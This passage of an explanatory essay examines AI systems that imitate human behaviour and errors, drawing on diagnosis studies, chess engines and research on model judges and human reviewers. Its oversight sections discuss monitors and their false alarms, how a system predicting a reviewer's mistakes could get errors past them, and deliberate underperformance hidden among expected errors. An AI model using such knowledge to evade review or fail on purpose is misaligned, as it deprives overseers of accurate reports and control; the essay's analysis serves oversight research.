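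Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reduced these running times to about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent alone saves only about 1% of the steps. The result matters because researchers had conjectured that no such improvement was possible and used that conjecture to argue that many other problems were hard too.

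Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified and extended it. It builds mainly on a method for multiplying matrices that Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips the parts of that calculation that contribute only to unwanted entries in the answer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

An accurate model of experts in this field would probably have tried the same approaches and concluded, as they did, that the problem was as hard as it looked. It might still have found the algorithm eventually, since people do make discoveries, but the experts had had Coppersmith's method for more than 40 years without finding it. Claude was first trained to predict human text, so imitation may well have contributed to the discovery. But a system limited to the experts' likely choices would have been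 much less likely to find the algorithm.

### Copying only the best experts

The simplest way to improve an imitator is to choose better demonstrators. In the study by Nori and colleagues, the best physician scored 41%, about twice the physicians' average. A copy of that physician would still have been right only about half as often as MAI-DxO, which scored between 79.9% and 85.5% at its main settings.

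Some of the top physician's 41% was probably luck. Each physician saw about 36 cases, and if all 21 physicians had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about a third by chance. Designers who pick the top performer from a short test will often get a copy that does worse than the test suggested. They will also have fewer recordings to train it on, and the chess models show that experts are harder to copy than average players.

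Designers could instead copy a specialist in each field and send each case to the right copy. This should beat a copy of any generalist, because no doctor can master all of medicine. The Microsoft studies did not test specialists, so they don't show how much of the gap this would close.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Imitation keeps its guarantee even when hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, which Carey finds somewhat consoling. Developers could build on imitation by emulating human brains, or by splitting a hard question into small steps for imitated people to answer. But Carey argues that such schemes can basically only produce a system that thinks faster than people, not better. For example, a thousand copies of a doctor who has never heard of a disease can see a thousand times as many patients, but none of the copies will diagnose it.

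In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined lists of possible diagnoses that doctors had made independently. Groups of two were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of nonspecialists were also more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' fields. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) examined the same approach for general practitioners, using simulated groups.

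Nine imitators of different doctors could therefore be better together than any one of those doctors, and would cost much less than nine doctors. Nine imitators of the same doctor would share the same gaps in knowledge, so combining them would remove only that doctor's inconsistencies, much as sampling at a low temperature does. Combining opinions also can't produce a diagnosis that none of the imitators suggested.

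More time can also lead to better answers. References raised the physicians' score on the hard cases from 22% to 36%, and a fast imitator could do the equivalent of weeks of reading before deciding. But doctors rarely spend weeks on one patient, so the imitator would have few examples to learn from.

Running many copies helps most when a correct answer is easy to recognize. Suppose a copied researcher has a one in 1,000 chance of solving some problem within a year. If the copies' chances are independent, 3,000 of them have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^3000). This would work in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, as Claude did for the main results on 3SUM. It would not work as well for business plans, because someone would have to score 3,000 plans on a proxy objective and take the highest-scoring one. That can make a harmful plan up to 3,000 times as likely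 as it would be with one copy. Carey's claim therefore holds best for work in which good answers are hard to recognize.

### Dividing a task into imitated steps

Splitting a task into steps keeps each decision within human ability, but each step adds another chance of error. If a task needs 50 steps and an imitator gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets the whole task right 36% of the time. If three imitators vote on every step and their errors are independent, this rises to 94%. But if all three share half of their errors, it rises only to about 60%.

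MAI-DxO divides its work in a similar way. A single language model plays five doctors with different jobs, such as keeping a list of likely diagnoses, arguing against the leading diagnosis and looking for cheaper tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons found in hospitals, asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

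Nori and colleagues found that the panel raised the accuracy of various models by an average of 11 percentage points and helped weaker models most. It raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, and running several panels in parallel raised it to 85.5%. Good organization might therefore help imitators of ordinary doctors a lot. But o3 alone was almost four times as accurate as the physicians, so most of MAI-DxO's advantage came from the model rather than from how the panel divided the work.

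### When the errors are the product

In some uses, customers want human errors. The best evidence comes from sparring partners. The best version of the chess model Allie, which added some search to imitation, was close to an even match for its human opponents, with an expected score of about 57 to 43 over a hundred games. Beginners could expect about two points in a hundred games against the version that always played its top choice.

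Imitation can even improve performance when a system has to work with people. In the Diplomacy tournament, the programs that stayed close to human play did far better than the one trained only against itself.

Game designers playtest to learn where players will get stuck, and an optimal player never gets stuck. A puzzle designer could use a network like McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's blunder predictor to rank puzzles by difficulty before anyone has tried them, though its predictions about groups were tested only on positions that many people had already reached.

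Simulated users are less reliable. Suppose 5% of customers misread the date field on a booking site. A simulated user that always gives the most common response will never make this mistake, so the company won't find the problem. The post-trained assistants in the survey experiments had this weakness. A base model, or one trained on records of real customers, would probably make a better test.

Tutoring research has shown that models can reproduce particular misconceptions and write convincing wrong answers for multiple-choice tests. This helps people who write tests, but it isn't evidence that pupils learn more or that trainee teachers get better at teaching. The chess results have the same limitation, since an evenly matched opponent may be more enjoyable without being a better teacher.

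Copying doctors' mistakes could also be useful. A hospital could run a model of its own doctors alongside a more accurate system and ask for a second opinion on cases the doctors would probably miss.

### Competitors who do not hold back

Imitating people doesn't hurt a developer that sells human-like opponents, but a developer of diagnostic systems could lose most of its customers by doing so. Few hospitals would choose a system that misses 53 emergency diagnoses in 100 over one that misses 20. Imitating physicians might not save money either. In the study by Nori and colleagues, the physicians' visits and tests cost an average of $2,963 per case, while one version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy for about $2,400.

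The developer would bear this loss alone, but everyone would share the safety benefit. Suppose five companies sell equally risky systems to equal numbers of customers, and one of them switches to safe imitators. The total risk falls by a fifth if its customers stay, and hardly at all if they all move to the other four companies.

Compromises between imitation and optimization face the same pressure. A company that sells quantilizers can usually get a better score by lowering q a little, and if its competitors do the same, it has a reason to lower q again. Several language model developers have already made a similar choice by dropping the KL penalty for problems with checkable answers. That was reasonable for those problems, but it suggests that developers won't keep a model close to human behaviour for its own sake when doing so makes it perform worse.

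A rule that applied to every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage. Regulators would need a way to tell whether a system behaves like a person, and measures such as move-matching accuracy are not good enough for that. A rule covering diagnosis would also deny patients more accurate diagnoses, which would be hard to defend unless the danger were clear.

Developers could more easily accept the loss of usefulness if they used imitation in only some parts of a system. A stronger model could suggest diagnoses or search for proofs, where a doctor or a proof checker can examine the result. An imitator of careful staff could handle payments or patient records, where human skill is usually enough. This would keep much of the stronger model's value. But checking a proof doesn't reveal what else the model did while looking for it, so the developer would also have to restrict what the stronger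 model can access.

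## What human-like errors do to oversight

When a person checks an imitator's work, safety depends on how many of its errors the person catches. Human-like errors could be easier to catch, because people know what mistakes to expect from one another, or harder, because a reviewer may make the same mistake as the system and see nothing wrong.

### Checks designed for human mistakes

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that people have become very good at catching human mistakes. For example, hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments so that none stay inside the patient. Human errors tend to cluster in subjects a person knows little about, and the person often admits to being unsure. Schneier and Sanders write that language models make errors at seemingly random times and with full confidence, so the old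 checks catch fewer of them. One of their suggestions is to train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalizing unintelligible ones more heavily.

This is an opinion essay, and it probably overstates how random the models' errors are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the essay's argument still applies well to imitators. If a company's payment software already asks for confirmation when a clerk types an unusual amount, it should also catch a misplaced decimal point from a model of that clerk.

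Supervisors can also compare a system's behaviour with a known error profile. If a model that imitates payments clerks starts splitting single payments into forty small ones, which clerks hardly ever do, supervisors have reason to investigate even before they know what is wrong. Software can identify chess players by their style, so it could probably detect when a model stops behaving like its demonstrators.

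False alarms would be a problem, though. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of normal actions and 90% of harmful ones, and one action in 100,000 is harmful. In a million actions, it would flag about 1,000 normal ones and nine of the ten harmful ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The monitor would also tend to miss harmful actions that look like ordinary carelessness.

### Partners that a weaker player can follow

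Chess players who copy an engine's recommended move often find that they don't know how to continue. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built engines that avoid leaving a weaker partner in this situation. They tested them in two kinds of team chess, with the Maia network for 1100-rated players as the weak partner on both sides:

- In the tag-team version, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other.
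- In "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece and Maia chooses a move with it.

The opposing team's strong player was a superhuman version of Leela. Hamade and colleagues designed three engines to play against it in Leela's place. Tree adds a search to Maia's predictions. Expector uses models of the other players to simulate what they might do next, then chooses the move that gives its team the best average chance of winning. Attuned is a version of Leela trained further on games between such teams.

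The table shows each engine's share of the points, counting a draw as half a win. Two results are ranges because the paper reports slightly different figures in different places.

| Engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% (tag-team version) |

All three engines lost badly to Leela in ordinary chess but beat it when both sides had a weak partner. Weakness alone was not enough, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5% in the tag-team version. In that version, Expector's moves lost slightly more winning chance than Leela's, by 0.21 percentage points per move, but its partner's moves lost 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner.

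Some of this advantage came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57%. The partner-only result is better evidence for oversight, while the trap-setting result is a concern because a system that can predict a reviewer's mistakes could use that knowledge to get errors past the reviewer.

The engines also depended on having the right model of their partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the generic Maia with models of 23 individual players, Expector's median score fell to 53.3%, but it was still clearly ahead with 18 of them. Expector scored only 44% with a weakened Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia but played differently. No people took part, so nobody knows how well these engines would work with human partners.

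A supervisor also has to judge when to trust a stronger partner. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) paired the 1900-rated Maia with a Leela network of similar strength, and a manager chose between their moves whenever they disagreed. Against a fixed opponent, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. The team scored up to 50% with a strong version of Stockfish as manager, and 54% with a network that had learned which partner to trust in which positions. Knowing where each partner goes wrong was more useful than being very good at chess. But when Leela was much stronger than Maia, the situation most like a person supervising a superhuman system, neither manager did better than Leela alone.

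### Reasoning that a weaker reader can use

Hamade and colleagues call a move interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) apply a similar test to written reasoning. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 language models on problems in mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. They showed weaker models increasingly long portions of a solution and checked whether those models could finish the problem.

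More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker ones (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be both capable and easy to follow.

In mathematics, weak models were also better at detecting errors in the more useful reasoning. On a scale where 1 means catching every error with no false alarms, a weak monitor scored 0.80 on Kimi-K2's naturally occurring errors and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. In graduate science, usefulness made no difference to error detection once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length, probably because the monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts. The readers were all models, and people may find different reasoning easy to follow.

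Neither study suggests that a system must make human errors to be easy to follow. Expector predicts its partner's mistakes without copying them, and clear reasoning can lead to a correct answer. This weakens the case for copying errors to aid oversight, because designers may be able to get much of the benefit from a system that accounts for human limits without sharing them.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

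Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and a reviewer misses 20% of its errors. Then 2% of its answers are wrong and get through. If the errors are human-like and the reviewer misses 60% of them, 6% get through. The human-like model's error rate would have to fall to about 3.3% to match the first model's 2%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to judge whether these numbers are realistic. For true-or-false questions, let m be the model's error rate, r the reviewer's error rate when working alone, and ρ the correlation between their errors:

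share of questions both get wrong = m × r + ρ × √(m(1 − m)) × √(r(1 − r))

If m is 10% and r is 20%, the share of questions both get wrong is 2% plus ρ times 12%. That share is 2% with no correlation and 6% with a correlation of one-third. At the highest possible correlation, two-thirds, it reaches 10%, and the reviewer catches none of the model's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open language models and found a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. At that correlation, 5% of answers in the example would be wrong and get through. So the 6% is plausible when models check other models, although none of the 15 was designed to copy people's mistakes.

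An imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain wouldn't avoid the problem, because the person it asks may make the same mistake.

### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied whether such judges favour models that share their mistakes. They first measured how much more similar two models' answers were than their accuracy would explain. Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers.

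Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and it remained positive, between 0.35 and 0.65, after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

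Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. Both findings are correlations from older models, and Goel and colleagues note that proving cause and effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

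Choosing a judge from another model family may not help much. In one test by Gorbett and colleagues, which read answers from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the answers. Adding more judges doesn't always help either. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

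Pooling works better when one correct objection is enough. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 of them, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also increase as reviewers are added.

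Another way to find shared errors is to look for contradictions. If two models both label "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true, they must share an error, and we can detect it without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues point out that this check misses consistent errors, where both models label the false statement as true and the true one as false. Human misconceptions are often consistent, so the check would probably miss many of the errors that an imitator shares with its reviewer.

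### What human reviewers miss

The most direct evidence about people comes from translation. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada had 28 Japanese students correct a machine translation of an English text. A few years earlier, Yamada had given 43 similar students a translation of the same text by an older kind of program. The newer program's errors were much more like the students' own.

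| | Older program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors before correction | 31 | 10 |
| Share that students corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students missed 32% of the human-like errors and 22% of the others, a much smaller gap than the 60% and 20% in the example. The gap may not be real, since Yamada's conclusion describes it as not significant. The newer program's corrected translations were still better, because it made fewer errors to begin with. Two sentences were especially hard to correct in both experiments, so the newer program may simply have removed the easy errors and left the hard ones. In one of these sentences, an executive "turned to" a company, and most students didn't notice that the program's fluent translation said "moved to".

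People also miss many errors in other kinds of AI output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got about 31% of questions wrong. People working without help got fewer than a third of those questions right (8.9% of all questions). Making a system's errors less human doesn't ensure that people will catch them, because some questions are too hard for the reviewer.

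People and AI systems can also come to share errors while working together. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a trial in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy. In another trial, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the model answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

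They propose that hospitals measure shared errors before adopting a system, by having doctors and the system diagnose the same cases separately. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the doctors are wrong in 8%, only the system in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The doctors are therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases overall and the system in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, so shared errors are about twice as common as they would be by chance. A system that imitates those doctors well would probably do badly on this test, because its designers intended it to fail on the cases the doctors find difficult.

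Models that imitate human errors need reviewers who make different errors. A teacher can recognize the mistake when a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, but another pupil with the same habit will miss it. A 1900-rated chess player would likewise be a better reviewer for a model of 1300-rated players than another 1300-rated player. Suitable reviewers are harder to find when the people being imitated are already the best experts available.

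### Telling copied errors from other failures

A wrong answer is harder to interpret when it comes from a system that imitates human errors than when it comes from an ordinary system, where an evaluator can treat it as a fault to fix. The imitator may be working as intended, it may lack the ability to do better, or it may be failing deliberately, for example to hide what it can do. A single wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, so the evaluator needs other evidence.

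| Cause | Where the errors occur | What happens when someone asks for its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copied error | Where the demonstrators make them, about as often | Usually improves, if it has learned better answers |
| Lack of ability | Wherever the task is too hard for the system | Still wrong |
| Intended failure | Where failing serves some aim of the system | May improve or stay wrong |

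If a system still gives a wrong answer when asked for its best one, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is failing on purpose. Further training can sometimes help. When researchers retrained Maia-2's final layer, they found that much of the ability to choose good moves was already there. But this only shows that the system could have done better. To learn why it didn't, the evaluator has to compare its errors with those of the people it was trained to imitate, and check whether the system's errors change with the consequences of failing.

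When a system is expected to make mistakes, a few deliberate ones are much harder to find. Suppose clerks wrongly approve 5% of invalid invoices, and a system that imitates them approves 5.1%, where the extra 0.1 percentage points are deliberate. Even if the evaluator knew the clerks' rate exactly, they would need about 190,000 invalid invoices for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the system were supposed to approve none, a single approval would be a reason to investigate. With the imitating system, the evaluator could do better by looking for patterns than by counting errors, such as by checking whether the extra approvals all benefit the same supplier.

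When a model is designed to make human-like errors, operators can also excuse almost any failure as something a person might have done. To prevent this, designers could state in advance which errors they expect and how often. They could also record the skill level and temperature used for each decision, and the probability the model gave to its action. If that probability was one in a million, the error would be hard to explain as an ordinary human slip.

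### What users should know

People who ask a system for help usually assume they are getting its best answer. Suppose a tax program copies how ordinary people fill in their returns, including the deductions they forget. It could predict very accurately what the user would have written, and the user would still pay too much tax. Being honest with users would require telling them whose behaviour the program copies, roughly how often those people are wrong, and whether a better answer is available.

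Telling people that a system makes human-like errors doesn't have to spoil the uses in which they want those errors. Tang and colleagues report that players who chose to challenge the Maia bots on Lichess asked for a rematch about 41% of the time. A trainee teacher can know that a simulated pupil will make mistakes without knowing which ones, and can see the mistakes explained afterwards.

A system can also predict the human error and report the better answer alongside it. A chess tutor might tell a learner that players at their level usually push the pawn to b6, but that capturing on a6 wins. Maia could supply the prediction and Stockfish the better move. Reporting both keeps most of the teaching value of a human-like model without presenting a mistake as advice. It also gives evaluators a record of what the system could have done.

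But a system that can report the better answer is no longer limited to human skill. Its designers lose whatever safety that limit provided and must find another way to control the stronger part of the system. Users may also stop thinking for themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed them its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two likeliest answers to questions it was unsure about, which raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions, and they improved much less when the model was wrong.

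The order in which people see things therefore matters. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's. A system that reports both a predicted error and a better answer could likewise wait for the user's answer before showing either. It should also work out the better answer without seeing the user's, so that it doesn't just agree with them.

Some choices have no better answer to report. If someone is deciding between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,500, the system could tell them what most people choose and what each option is worth on average, but not that taking the sure money is a mistake.
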